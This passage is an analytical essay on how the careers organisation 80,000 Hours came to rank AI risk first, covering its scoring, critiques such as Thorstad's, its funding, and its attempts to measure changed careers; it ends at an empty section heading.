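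Zac Kenton's case shows how the channels worked together. In 2016 Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics and expected to become an academic. The career guide led Kenton to effective altruism and then to AI safety. An adviser later introduced Kenton to safety researchers and helped plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 Kenton had a research post in AI safety at Oxford.

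The job board steered people towards the vacancies that staff chose to list. In 2018 it added more than 50 vacancies a month and sent over 5,000 clicks a month to employers' sites. Some users reported finding jobs through it at DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy. The staff wondered whether the board could change careers without personal contact.

80,000 Hours also looked for people to fill specific vacancies. Peter McIntyre, a staff member, began headhunting full-time in September 2018 and filled a senior operations post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Habiba Islam, a barrister turned consultant, had heard 80,000 Hours' first presentation as a student in 2011. She took an administrative job at the Global Priorities Institute and Bostrom's institute after MacAskill and 80,000 Hours both encouraged her to apply.

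80,000 Hours and effective altruism groups, including university groups, sent people to each other. Readers who had no contacts in their field often joined a local group or went to one of the movement's conferences, and Brundage recommended the groups as places to gain experience and find collaborators. In 2018, 22 people who had substantially changed their career plans told 80,000 Hours how they had first heard of it. Eight had heard of it through the movement and one at a university activities fair.

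### A careers service for longtermists

By the end of 2018, members of the movement were complaining on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours focused too much on people who could enter its priority paths and too little on other graduates who wanted to do good. This narrow focus mattered more because the website also introduced many people to the movement. In a survey of effective altruists that 80,000 Hours quoted, a quarter of those who joined in 2018 had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. Many came to the website for general careers advice but found a list of jobs they could not get.

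80,000 Hours accepted that this could demoralise people and said it deeply regretted any harm, but it didn't change course. It was fairly confident that focusing on the narrower audience would do more good over the next few years, and it had neither the staff to serve both groups nor a good way to keep them apart. It promised to be clearer about whom the advice was for and how competitive the top suggestions were. It also thought people exaggerated the difficulty, since a significant fraction of graduates could get some of the government jobs it rated highly. It invited others to provide services it would not, such as advising in global health and factory farming and more support for people earning to give.

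This reply makes sense for a small team that trusts its ranking. It does little for readers who could enter a priority path but don't share the values behind the ranking. 80,000 Hours later listed promising careers beyond the priority paths, but that didn't solve the problem, because those careers were also chosen for their influence on the long-term future.

The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo, who had founded Effective Altruism Israel and given careers advice locally for several years, took up the invitation. After 80,000 Hours published a post on gaps in the careers field, they contacted 80,000 Hours and started their own organisation, Probably Good. In *New career guidance organization*, Probably Good promised advice that fitted each person's values and circumstances, whether they cared about global poverty, wanted to earn to give or hoped to do some good inside a large company. It would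 send people to 80,000 Hours if that suited them better. In its case for funding work to fill the gap, it judged that longtermists were already "fairly well served", while guidance on global health, climate change or mental health was scarce and tended to be shallow.

Many forum readers disliked the name Probably Good, and one worried that it sounded like settling for something decent. The founders replied that they worried more about readers being overconfident. They said 80,000 Hours had stressed its uncertainty clearly and repeatedly, yet people had still treated its advice as settled. A numbered list of problems followed by a numbered list of careers probably encourages this, even with caveats. Probably Good relaunched its one-to-one advising in April 2025, the same year 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to AGI.

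### The 2022 profile

In August 2022 Benjamin Hilton, a former British civil servant, replaced Wiblin's AI profile with the longest and most detailed profile 80,000 Hours had published. Hilton wrote it for people who knew the website but not the movement. It opens with a summary, followed by an overall rating of "highest priority" and an assessment of scale, neglectedness and solvability. It then discusses the risks in detail and lists ways to help, from technical research to journalism. Hilton's figures differed a good deal from Wiblin's.

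| | Wiblin, 2017 | Hilton, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk within 100 years | 1% to 10%, of a serious catastrophe | About 10%, of an existential catastrophe |
| People working directly on it | Fewer than 100 | About 300 |
| Annual spending | About $10 million | About $50 million (in 2020) |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort removes about 1% of the risk | "Moderately tractable" |

The estimate of the risk had gone up even though it now referred to a more extreme disaster. Hilton based it on other people's estimates, which used a variety of methods, and wrote that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. About two-thirds of the 300 people, or roughly 200, did technical research. The policy career review had put that group at 20 to 50 some months earlier, so 80,000 Hours had probably left an old figure in the review.

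The field had tripled to about 300 people since 2017, but the estimated risk had also roughly tripled, to 10%. If doubling the effort still removed 1% of the risk, one more person would lower it by 10% × 1% ÷ 300, or about 0.0003 percentage points, the same as in 2017. This estimate is very uncertain. Hilton's 90% confidence interval for the number of people ran from 100 to 1,500, and combining that with the experts' range for the risk gives answers that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

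A reader asked how only 300 people could be working on a problem that had been at the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton replied that the count was strict and excluded people who were still training and people who wrote about the problem, including Hilton. Few people outside the movement worked on it, and the movement had perhaps 10,000 engaged members, of whom one or two thousand focused on the long-term future or existential risk. If nearly all 300 came from that smaller group, between 15% and 30% of it already worked full-time on AI. Hilton also mentioned a shortage of senior people to train newcomers. Persuading more readers to switch careers would not quickly relieve that shortage, and might leave more people waiting for training.

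Hilton thanked 48 people for their comments and mentioned "many spirited disagreements" with them. Wiblin had consulted far fewer people, though most of Hilton's reviewers also came from the field or the movement. By August 2026, 80,000 Hours had replaced the profile with *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* and separate profiles on dangers such as power-seeking AI, catastrophic misuse and extreme concentration of power.

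## How the ranking is decided and what it depends on

Hilton's 2022 profile gave AI no numerical score. 80,000 Hours had moved away from adding up points, so readers could no longer work out why one problem ranked above another. In December 2023 Vasco Grilo asked on the EA Forum how the staff arrived at the order, including whether they averaged people's ratings, whose ratings they used, and how much each one counted. Grilo thought the rankings probably shaped the careers of many people who join the effective altruism movement. In the movement's 2022 survey, 58% of about 3,480 respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved.

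### One person's decision

Arden Koehler, the website director, said that a "point person" decides the ranking, without a vote. Koehler, who has that role, surveys staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discusses the problems with colleagues, and then decides how to combine these views. Koehler conceded that this gives one person's views "an outsized influence", but said the aim was a list that the whole organisation could stand behind. The arrangement had become formal only that year, when 80,000 Hours had two research staff.

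Koehler also starts from the previous list and treats it as a prior, meaning an opinion to revise as evidence comes in. That list reflected earlier research and the views of people like Todd, Wiblin and their colleague Howie Lempel. Sometimes rewriting a problem's profile leads staff to move it. More often they move a problem in response to a survey, feedback or an event in the world, and look into it further afterwards.

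Starting from the old list makes sense for a team of two because it keeps the order from changing sharply with each survey. But it also means that AI keeps the first place it reached in 2016 until something displaces it. Without scores, nobody can tell whether its lead is growing or shrinking.

Koehler gave two reasons for dropping the scores. The rough calculations behind them were not "actually driving our views", and the numbers suggested more precision than the staff had. The first reason is more surprising, because it means that anyone persuaded by AI's 27 points in 2017 had relied on the scores more than the staff did. Koehler added that scale, neglectedness and solvability still substantially drive the ranking, though the staff no longer put numbers on them.

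This makes it harder to say what the staff are comparing. In *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, the philosopher Michael Plant argued that people can rule out some problems without looking at solutions, because the problem is tiny, hopeless or about to be solved anyway. To rank the rest, they have to estimate how much good an extra person would do, which they can only do with particular solutions in mind. On this view, "AI is more pressing than global health" means that an extra person would do more good through the best known ways of making AI safer than through the best known ways of preventing disease.

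If Plant is right, the ranking depends on which solutions the staff and their advisers know about. 80,000 Hours warns that its views on problems unrelated to advanced AI will go out of date now that it no longer investigates them. Its staff will hear about promising new projects in AI much sooner than those in other areas, such as tuberculosis, and AI may look more solvable partly for that reason.

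### Requests for more openness

Grilo appreciated the answer but suggested that 80,000 Hours try combining estimates with a formula, as forecasters usually do, to see whether the order changed. Grilo also suggested scoring problems on the factors that actually drove the staff's views. Koehler was unsure that a new scoring model should be a priority with so little research capacity, and expected it to have the old problem of false precision.

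80,000 Hours doesn't publish the surveys either, but it describes the kind of people it asks. A commenter called Guy asked how it chose between advisers who share its values and advisers who are experts in their fields. Koehler said that it was often ideal to have both, but that the usual obstacle was finding credible experts who would give up their time, while people who shared the organisation's values were more excited to help. Grilo pointed out that the website named only six advisers, including Toby Ord, and that all six had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were too many others to list.

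The worry about precision is a good reason not to publish a score of 27, but it doesn't apply to the surveys. 80,000 Hours could report how many advisers put each problem first without implying a precise measurement. Readers could then see whether nearly all advisers put AI first or it leads by only a few votes, and whether advisers from outside the movement agree with those inside it.

Grilo proposed replacing 80,000 Hours' single list of problems with several, each using a different measure. Grilo expected farmed animals to come first on welfare over the next few decades, pandemics on catastrophic risk and AI on the risk of extinction this century, with global health and development a strong contender on economic growth. In 2023 climate change was fifth on the main list, while factory farming and global health were in an unranked group of "problems many of our readers prioritise". Grilo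 thought these positions should be reversed because climate change was less likely to come first on any of the measures.

A university teacher who encouraged students to rethink their careers wrote that it was hard to recommend 80,000 Hours to those who weren't longtermists, and wished that the biggest careers service in the movement were "non-partisan". Koehler denied that it was partisan, saying the staff were trying to work out which problems were most pressing, all things considered, and to tell readers the answer. In another forum discussion, *should 80 000 hours have more near termist career content*, a staff member gave a similar reply, adding that the team was small and that more material for mid-career readers would probably do more good.

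These replies are consistent, but they assume that readers can treat the list as one group's opinion. In September 2023 the organisation's second podcast, 80k After Hours, released an episode on common career mistakes, *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*. The first topic in its summary is "Taking 80,000 Hours' rankings too seriously".

### The beliefs that put AI first

80,000 Hours now says it is "pretty sure" that its ranking is wrong in at least some ways, and names four beliefs that probably matter most to the order. The first is that AGI may arrive very soon and transform the world, with effects that last a very long time. The second is that existential and catastrophic risks deserve special attention because of their scale. The third is that all future generations matter and that people alive now can affect them. The fourth is that it is worth working on problems even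 when nobody knows what will help, or whether anything will. It also describes how the list would change if a reader rejected some of these beliefs.

| What the reader believes | What would lead, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| All four | Risks from AI |
| AGI may transform the world by 2030, but only people alive now count | Plausibly still AI and pandemics |
| None of the four | AI stands out less; factory farming and global health move up |
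| None of the four, and animals don't count | Possibly global health |

The second row is the most informative. In 2017 AI had a clear lead only if future generations counted. The organisation now thinks AI would plausibly lead even without counting them, provided AGI comes soon. The ranking now depends much less on longtermism and much more on the belief that AGI is coming soon.

This makes the ranking easier to accept for people who care most about the present, and easier for events to refute. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours staff called their focus on AI "a significant bet" and acknowledged that progress might plateau or that the risks might be lower than they think, in which case factory farming or global health could be more promising. A reader who rejected only the belief about AGI and still put future generations first would presumably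 choose engineered pandemics, which are dangerous even without AGI and ranked just below the main AI risks in 2026.

The ranking also depends on how much weight animal suffering gets. 80,000 Hours estimates that around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, and that all philanthropic work to end factory farming gets about $400 million a year. Anyone who gives animal suffering substantial weight but doubts the claims about AGI and the far future has a strong case for ranking factory farming above global health. 80,000 Hours also tends to rank factory farming above global health.

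The fourth belief is the one Srinivasan attacked in 2015. The staff rank problems by expected value, so they accept highly uncertain bets, but they acknowledge that other people prefer problems where they can be confident of helping. Someone with that preference could agree with 80,000 Hours about AGI, animals and the future and still choose malaria nets.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction undermines the usual case for reducing that risk. He doesn't dispute that the risk is high or that future people matter.

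He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

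Suppose people alive now can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries. Whatever the starting risk, the gain is *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it this century raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries (this one and the four expected after it), so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, halving it this century raises the chance of survival by only one point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

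Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one extra century of human life. That is a great deal, but one person can make only a tiny difference to the risk. Cutting it by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

He then changes the model in favour of the people he is criticising, whom he calls pessimists. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century when it is 20%. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century for ever still gains only five-ninths of a century. In a summary for the Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad concluded that people who warn of high risks may be supporting their opponents' case.

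Pessimists can still place a high value on reducing the risk if they accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils, the hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (The text of the paper says 160, but its table and formula give 160 for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the gain falls to 0.4. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second should probably enjoy the time that is left.

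Thorstad finds the usual reasons to expect a short time of perils unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but China and India each have over 15% of the world's people. Uniting the world would give either government less than seven times as many people to protect, and the pessimists need risk to fall by a much larger factor. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled rich societies that spend more and more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

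*Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall's reply to Thorstad, suggests that settling other planets could end the danger. Thorstad's companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), argues that published estimates ignore the other risks that people face if they survive one, and neglect how populations change. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog disputed that paper in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025).

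Expected value also provides a general reply. Someone who thinks the time of perils hypothesis has only a 10% chance of being true should still count a tenth of the 16 centuries, or 1.6 centuries, which is 16 times the result of the simple model. To answer this, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is very improbable, but his paper shows only that its best-known defences are weak.

Thorstad sets aside AI, the consideration that matters most here. He says in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk, but that the question is too large for the paper. 80,000 Hours expects AGI to have effects that may last a very long time, so it has more reason than most to think that the next few decades are unusually decisive. But a single authority with that much power looks a lot like the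 AI-enabled seizure of power that 80,000 Hours ranks among the worst dangers, which is a reason to be uneasy about relying on AI to end the time of perils in this way.

Koehler told the teacher that the staff had discussed Thorstad's arguments after hearing him on a podcast. Koehler thought the arguments implied that reducing existential risk is probably not of "astronomical" value, though it could still be very valuable. Koehler also said that nobody should treat "this reduces existential risk" as a substitute for asking whether something is a top priority. The teacher thought Thorstad's critique was stronger, because it showed that some estimates put existential risk far ahead of everything else only under implausible assumptions.

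The old scoring table supports Koehler. 80,000 Hours treated a cut of one percentage point in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or 100 billion over a century. In Thorstad's simple model, with a total risk of 20%, the same cut is worth 5% of a century. For 8 billion people, that is 5% of 800 billion years of life, or 40 billion. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.5, which is less than one point on a scale where AI scored six points higher than health in poor countries. The objection weakens claims that start from an enormous future much more. For instance, the current 80,000 Hours guide illustrates the scale of the future with a million generations, but a civilisation with a 20% risk in each century could expect to last about four more centuries.

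In an EA Forum poll on whether effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do, Koehler agreed at 70%, but called it "insanely hard" to know what those effects will be.

### What a larger field does to the score

Neglectedness contributed more than any other factor to AI's lead over global health in 2017, and it is the factor that has changed most clearly since. In 2017, fewer than 100 people worked directly on AI risk, so 80,000 Hours gave it 8 points for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours has not rescored AI, but in 2026 it puts the number at less than 10,000, and a field of 10,000 scores 4 on its old table. Two points are a factor of ten, so if the field has 10,000 people and nothing else has changed, one more person does a hundredth as much good as in 2017.

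AI's total would then fall from 27 to 23. One more person would lower the risk of catastrophe by about three in a hundred million, saving roughly 250 lives in expectation instead of more than 20,000. That is still more than most careers save, but AI would no longer be clearly ahead, since the comparison 80,000 Hours once gave OmariZi would put factory farming at 21 to 23.

Funding for work against factory farming has grown too, at least quadrupling since 80,000 Hours scored the problem, which is enough to lower its neglectedness score by more than a point. Pandemic prevention gets $1 billion to $2 billion a year and scores about 4, so on the widest count of spending on AI risk, AI is no more neglected than pandemics.

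For AI to keep its old lead, its combined scale and solvability would have to be up to 100 times higher than in 2017. A higher probability of disaster could not account for a full 100-fold increase. Going from about 3%, the midpoint of Wiblin's range, to Hilton's 10% adds one point to the score, and going to 100% would add only three points, which is about a 33-fold increase.

The rest would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from dangers that 80,000 Hours now counts but the old profile barely covered, such as small groups using AI to seize power. Solvability may also have risen, because researchers can now test their ideas on powerful systems that didn't exist in 2017. If doubling the effort removed 10% of the risk instead of 1%, AI's score would rise by two points. But 80,000 Hours has published no such estimate, and because the field has grown so much, researchers have probably already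 taken the easiest opportunities.

Timing could matter about as much. If the danger peaks within ten years, people have only ten years to reduce it, so each year of work counts roughly ten times as much as if they had a century. Timing also explains the condition in the second row of the table of beliefs. When only people alive now are counted, AI's 2017 score was about 24. Adding a point for Hilton's higher risk estimate and subtracting four for the larger field leaves 21, about level with health in poor countries and behind the best health charities. AI would lead again only if AGI is close, the work has become more effective, or the field is much smaller than 10,000.

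The drop in AI risk's neglectedness score since 2017 may well be smaller, depending on whom one counts. The 80,000 Hours guide says that probably around 1,000 people do technical work on alignment and control, which aims to give AI the right goals and keep it in check, and that only tens work on many other AI risks. A field of 1,000 people scores 6, so alignment has lost two points since 2017, or one point on Hilton's estimate. A risk with a few dozen people working on it scores about 9, more than the whole field did in 2017. 80,000 Hours relies on this when it says that working on AI-enabled power grabs might be even more important than working on AI takeover, although it is unsure how likely or severe such power grabs would be.

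80,000 Hours split AI risk into narrower problems in June 2025. This helps AI in any comparison with an undivided "global health", because narrow problems tend to score better. But someone who joins the field works on one part of it, so the number of people working on that part is more relevant than the total for the field. A fair comparison would divide global health in the same way and match alignment against malaria.

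The hundredfold drop also depends on how quickly returns diminish, and 80,000 Hours assumes they are logarithmic. *against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticized the heuristic for ignoring how quickly returns diminish and for failing where a project does little good until all its parts are in place. If progress rose with the square root of the number of people, each newcomer would be only ten times less useful. Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety, so the drop could be tenfold or hundredfold, and AI could still rank first in either case. Readers can't check this from the list, because it starts from last year's order and gives no scores.

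### Funding and independence

80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026. Over £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and donated every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2021. No other donor has given more than £2 million. In May 2024, when the total was £30.9 million, 80,000 Hours listed its largest donor at over £20 million, so at least 64% of its money until then came from one foundation.

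Coefficient Giving is also a source of the research behind the list. It created the first version of the scoring framework, and 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* says the staff often draw on its work. 80,000 Hours staff also collaborate with Forethought, a research nonprofit that MacAskill set up.

80,000 Hours ranked AI first in April 2016, and the earliest grant on its donor list is from 2017, which is evidence against the suspicion that funding bought AI its place. The funder also had a rule that limited its early support. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)*, it had planned to give the smallest of three sums: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or enough to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. The second was the smallest, and the grant was $510,000. The rule meant that 80,000 Hours still had to persuade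 other donors.

The two organisations could still share a mistake without either putting pressure on the other. Coefficient Giving has reason to fund a careers service whose priorities it finds convincing, and 80,000 Hours reads Coefficient Giving's research partly because it trusts the people who wrote it. Each can then take the other's agreement as confirmation. The surveys have the same problem, since the staff seek out domain experts and "generalist advisors who share our values". Twenty advisers who have read the same reports provide much less evidence than twenty who reached their views independently.

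80,000 Hours acknowledges most of this. It says that the shared worldview lets it explore the implications for careers in depth but could be a source of bias, and that if the worldview were deeply mistaken, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out". It also recognizes that experts tend to overrate their own field, and tries to correct for this by consulting accomplished generalists who are somewhat removed from it. But people removed from AI research can still be close to effective altruism. Consulting people removed from the movement would test the list better, because the movement's ideas have shaped it from the start.

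## How many careers the advice changed

80,000 Hours has counted "plan changes" for most of its existence. A plan change is a change in someone's career plans that the organization attributes at least partly to its own help. Staff have redefined the measure several times, most drastically after a 2019 check suggested that they had been claiming about twice the credit they deserved.

### Defining a plan change

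80,000 Hours at first counted a significant plan change when it had shifted someone's confidence in a career path, a cause or a next step by 20% or more. Such a shift was hard to measure. Read literally, the definition also covered a person who went from 80% to 100% sure of what they already planned to do. In 2015 the staff adopted a simpler test, set out in *New definition of a significant plan change*. To count, a person had to tell the staff that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path and that they expected to do more good as a result.

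Moving from academia into politics counted as a change, as did switching from maths to economics or giving away an extra 10% of one's income. Deciding that AI was the most pressing problem did not count if the person kept the same job and gave to the same charities.

80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) starts its count with 218 responses to a survey that offered one respondent a $200 prize. Of these, 85 people said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly. The staff removed 13 whom they had counted the year before and 18 others, most of whom hadn't named a specific change, which left 54. Other surveys and coaching forms brought the all-time total to 188. Leaving out the vague answers was careful, but the staff still relied on each person's own account of what had caused the change. They knew this and planned to estimate separately,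 every year or two, how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

### Points for impact

A student who pledged a tenth of their income and a graduate who went into AI safety research each added one to this total, although the staff thought the second change far more valuable. They began to weight changes by the extra good they expected from each. According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' 2018 review, a 1-point change was worth roughly as much as one more person taking the Giving What We Can pledge, and about a quarter of the people in this group had taken it. People with 10-point changes often had about a 10% chance of making a 100-point one, such as a student starting graduate school with AI safety in mind. A 100-point change meant taking up a promising position on a priority path, such as AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, or having a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a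 year to give away.

80,000 Hours (2019) published these totals:

| Rating | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13 | 57 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 points | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| 100 points | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The staff dated each change to the year they learned of it or raised its rating, typically two or three years after the person first came across 80,000 Hours. They also downgraded nine changes and gave five people negative ratings, because they thought their advice had made those careers less useful. They suspected there were more such cases. 80,000 Hours has since described one, in which an adviser was too relaxed about the dangers of some biological research. The person they advised published work in the field to advance their career and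 later regretted it, fearing it might contribute to dangerous technology.

80,000 Hours awarded points on the assumption that its ranking of problems was correct. By the end of 2018, every 100-point change was in global catastrophic risks or in "meta" areas, such as building effective altruism. Someone who moved into an excellent job in global health, which had no priority path, would have struggled to score as highly. So the points show how well 80,000 Hours moved people towards its own priorities, which is a measure of good done only if the reader accepts those priorities.

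Ten people also accounted for 63% of the changes' estimated value. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) estimated how much extra money for the movement's funds would have been worth as much as each change. The total was about $56 million for some 3,200 changes, including $20 million for one person and $15 million for the next nine. The staff's range for the top person was $700,000 to $60 million, and they thought they would have put the figure at about $3 million a year earlier. They could share details of individual cases only with people considering a donation of more than $100,000, so most readers could not check the largest estimate.

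### The correction of 2019

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several gave it a much smaller role than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's effect on these careers by a factor of two. Five changes that had scored 100 points or more failed the stricter standard that the staff then adopted.

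80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found that year. It had been too optimistic about how easy it is to change someone's career, especially among people with ties to effective altruism, who might have changed careers anyway because of the rest of the movement. When it claimed to have sped up someone's career change, it had also ignored the skills and contacts the person would have gained in the meantime.

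80,000 Hours' largest funder was stricter on this question than 80,000 Hours itself, which bears on the worry that the two might simply confirm each other's opinions.

The staff replaced the points with two measures. A "criteria-based" plan change means that someone took a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. A "top" plan change is one that staff investigate in depth. Todd (2021) reported in *80,000 Hours Annual Review* that there were 188 criteria-based changes and 11 net new top ones in 2020. He was disappointed that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer plan changes than 2017 on a higher budget. His best guess was that rapid growth in readership between 2015 and 2017 had given the organisation a one-off boost from people who were easy to persuade.

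### From plan changes to placements

The staff did not repeat the in-depth case studies in the next two years. In the EA Forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022, Brenton Mayer, who had run the impact evaluation, listed the case studies' problems. They took hundreds of hours and lagged years behind events. Raters often disagreed with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier ratings. The people interviewed may have told staff what staff wanted to hear, and the public could not see the evidence. Another staff member said that cost-effectiveness per employee had probably fallen since 2020, but that nobody was sure by how much.

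Mayer preferred to weigh several imperfect sources, which is reasonable but gives outsiders less evidence to judge by. The 2019 review had 109 pages, the 2020 review had 42, and the review covering 2021 and 2022 had 14 plus appendices. 80,000 Hours has since moved to short updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews*. When a reader asked how cost-effective its extra spending was, a staff member replied that 80,000 Hours could not share much of the data because it contained personal details or came from other people's analyses.

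In September 2025 80,000 Hours published its review of 2023 to mid-2025, which gives figures for placements but no total of plan changes. The staff knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity, such as a grant or a volunteer project, through the job board in 2024, and 40 more in the part of 2025 the review covered. They thought the true number might be up to three times higher. Headhunting had contributed to 24 placements since 2023, from 491 searches.

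Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported about 181 placements through the job board. The staff learned of them mainly by surveying 91 employers. By summer 2026, the headhunters had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025, according to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*.

A placement is easier to verify than a plan change, but it is weaker evidence of influence. A researcher who decided years ago to work on AI safety and then found a job through the job board counts as a placement, although 80,000 Hours did not change their plans. The newer figures are therefore not comparable with the series that ended in 2018, and outsiders cannot tell from them whether the organisation now redirects more careers than it did then.

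### The share that went into AI

The most detailed account of where people went is from 2017. 80,000 Hours said that its largest focus that year was technical AI safety, and that more than 15 people were heading into research in the field through graduate school because of its advice. Most were in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and had heard of effective altruism without being active in it. Five others had turned towards AI policy or strategy, and some had taken support jobs at AI research organisations. Nine had gone to work for effective altruist organisations and four had switched to earning to give.

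The staff recorded 50 changes worth 10 points that year. If the 15 would-be researchers were all among them, AI accounted for at least 40% of the changes. But many had only begun their training. The staff judged that 40% of the people who made that year's changes had started to have an impact, compared with 72% the year before, when fewer had chosen research.

For 2018, 80,000 Hours described seven careers by name in its review and the notes. Four of the seven people ended up in AI research or policy, but the staff chose the examples. Both years' figures are consistent with an AI share of about half, and neither sample is good enough to conclude more. The 2023 to mid-2025 review has no figure for AI, but it lists five personal stories that the staff had added to the website, two of them about the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda.

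Some readers thought 80,000 Hours favoured AI work more strongly than it did. In November 2019 a post on the EA Forum described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Early the next year, Mayer asked several very engaged members of the movement how 80,000 Hours valued careers in AI compared with other work on the long-term future, then asked its staff the same question. According to 80,000 Hours, the members thought it valued AI careers, relative to that other work, two to five times more highly than it did. They also expected it to want about twice as much of the movement's labour in AI as it did.

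The staff considered announcing that most effective altruists should not be working on AI, but decided against it because a similar post about earning to give had caught on far more than they intended. They interviewed a sceptic, Ben Garfinkel, on the podcast and publicised longer lists of problems and careers. By July 2022 they suspected that they had overcorrected and were understating how much AI mattered to them.

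The number of recorded plan changes probably understates how much 80,000 Hours shifted people's views in those years. Someone who heard a simplified version of the advice from friends and chose a master's degree in machine learning because of it would not have appeared in any count.

### What the surveys add

The longest-running evidence from outside 80,000 Hours is the EA Survey, a questionnaire for members of the effective altruism movement. In 2017, 94 respondents (7.2%) had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In 2018 the share was 8% overall, but it rose from 9% among those who joined the movement in 2016 to a quarter among those who joined in 2018.

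The survey also asks what was important for getting involved, and people can name several things. About 51% named 80,000 Hours in 2020, 58% in 2022 and 59% in 2024, when it was the most common answer. The two questions measure different things, so these figures don't show a rise from 7% to 59%. In 2024 the survey also asked what had most influenced people's ability to have a positive impact. 80,000 Hours came second with 34%, behind personal connections.

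This is good evidence that 80,000 Hours helped to bring people into effective altruism and keep them there. It is weaker evidence that it led them to work on AI, because a person can join through the career guide and go on to work on malaria. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in 2022 respondents gave their highest ratings to global poverty and AI risk, with biosecurity close behind. Ratings of AI risk had risen in recent years, as we would expect if the advice had influenced people, but so had ratings of biosecurity, nuclear security and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours had never put animal welfare near the top of its list, so its ranking can't be the whole explanation for these increases.

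The rise could have come from existing members changing their minds, or from later members caring more about AI from the start. 80,000 Hours could have contributed to both, since it was recruiting a growing share of newcomers, but only the first involves anyone changing their priorities.

In 2022, 80,000 Hours surveyed its users. Half of the respondents (1,021 people) said that 80,000 Hours had increased the impact of their careers, and among them the staff identified 266 criteria-based plan changes. Another 26 people said it had reduced their impact, usually because it had demoralised them or led them into work that suited them badly. Asked which problems were most pressing, 59% of respondents named AI safety and policy, 49% climate change and 47% poverty and health. Many users evidently took the careers advice without adopting the whole ranking.

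These proportions are hard to use because of how the staff found respondents. They advertised the survey in the newsletter, on the podcast and on social media. They also emailed everyone they had advised, people they knew they had helped into particular jobs, and people whose plan changes they had already recorded. Most respondents, 61%, had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours. The 266 people were 13% of respondents and about 0.1% of the 279,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of that year. The true rate among subscribers could be almost anywhere between those two percentages.

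Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey measured the effect on careers more directly. It asked people doing or heading for work on longtermist priorities what had been important in getting them there, and many named 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the sample did not depend on who read the newsletter. But the sample included only people who were in such work or close to it, many of whom Open Philanthropy knew through the effective altruism movement. It probably missed readers who had tried and given up, or who had taken the advice and regretted it. By the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy had not repeated the survey.

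### Whether they would have gone anyway

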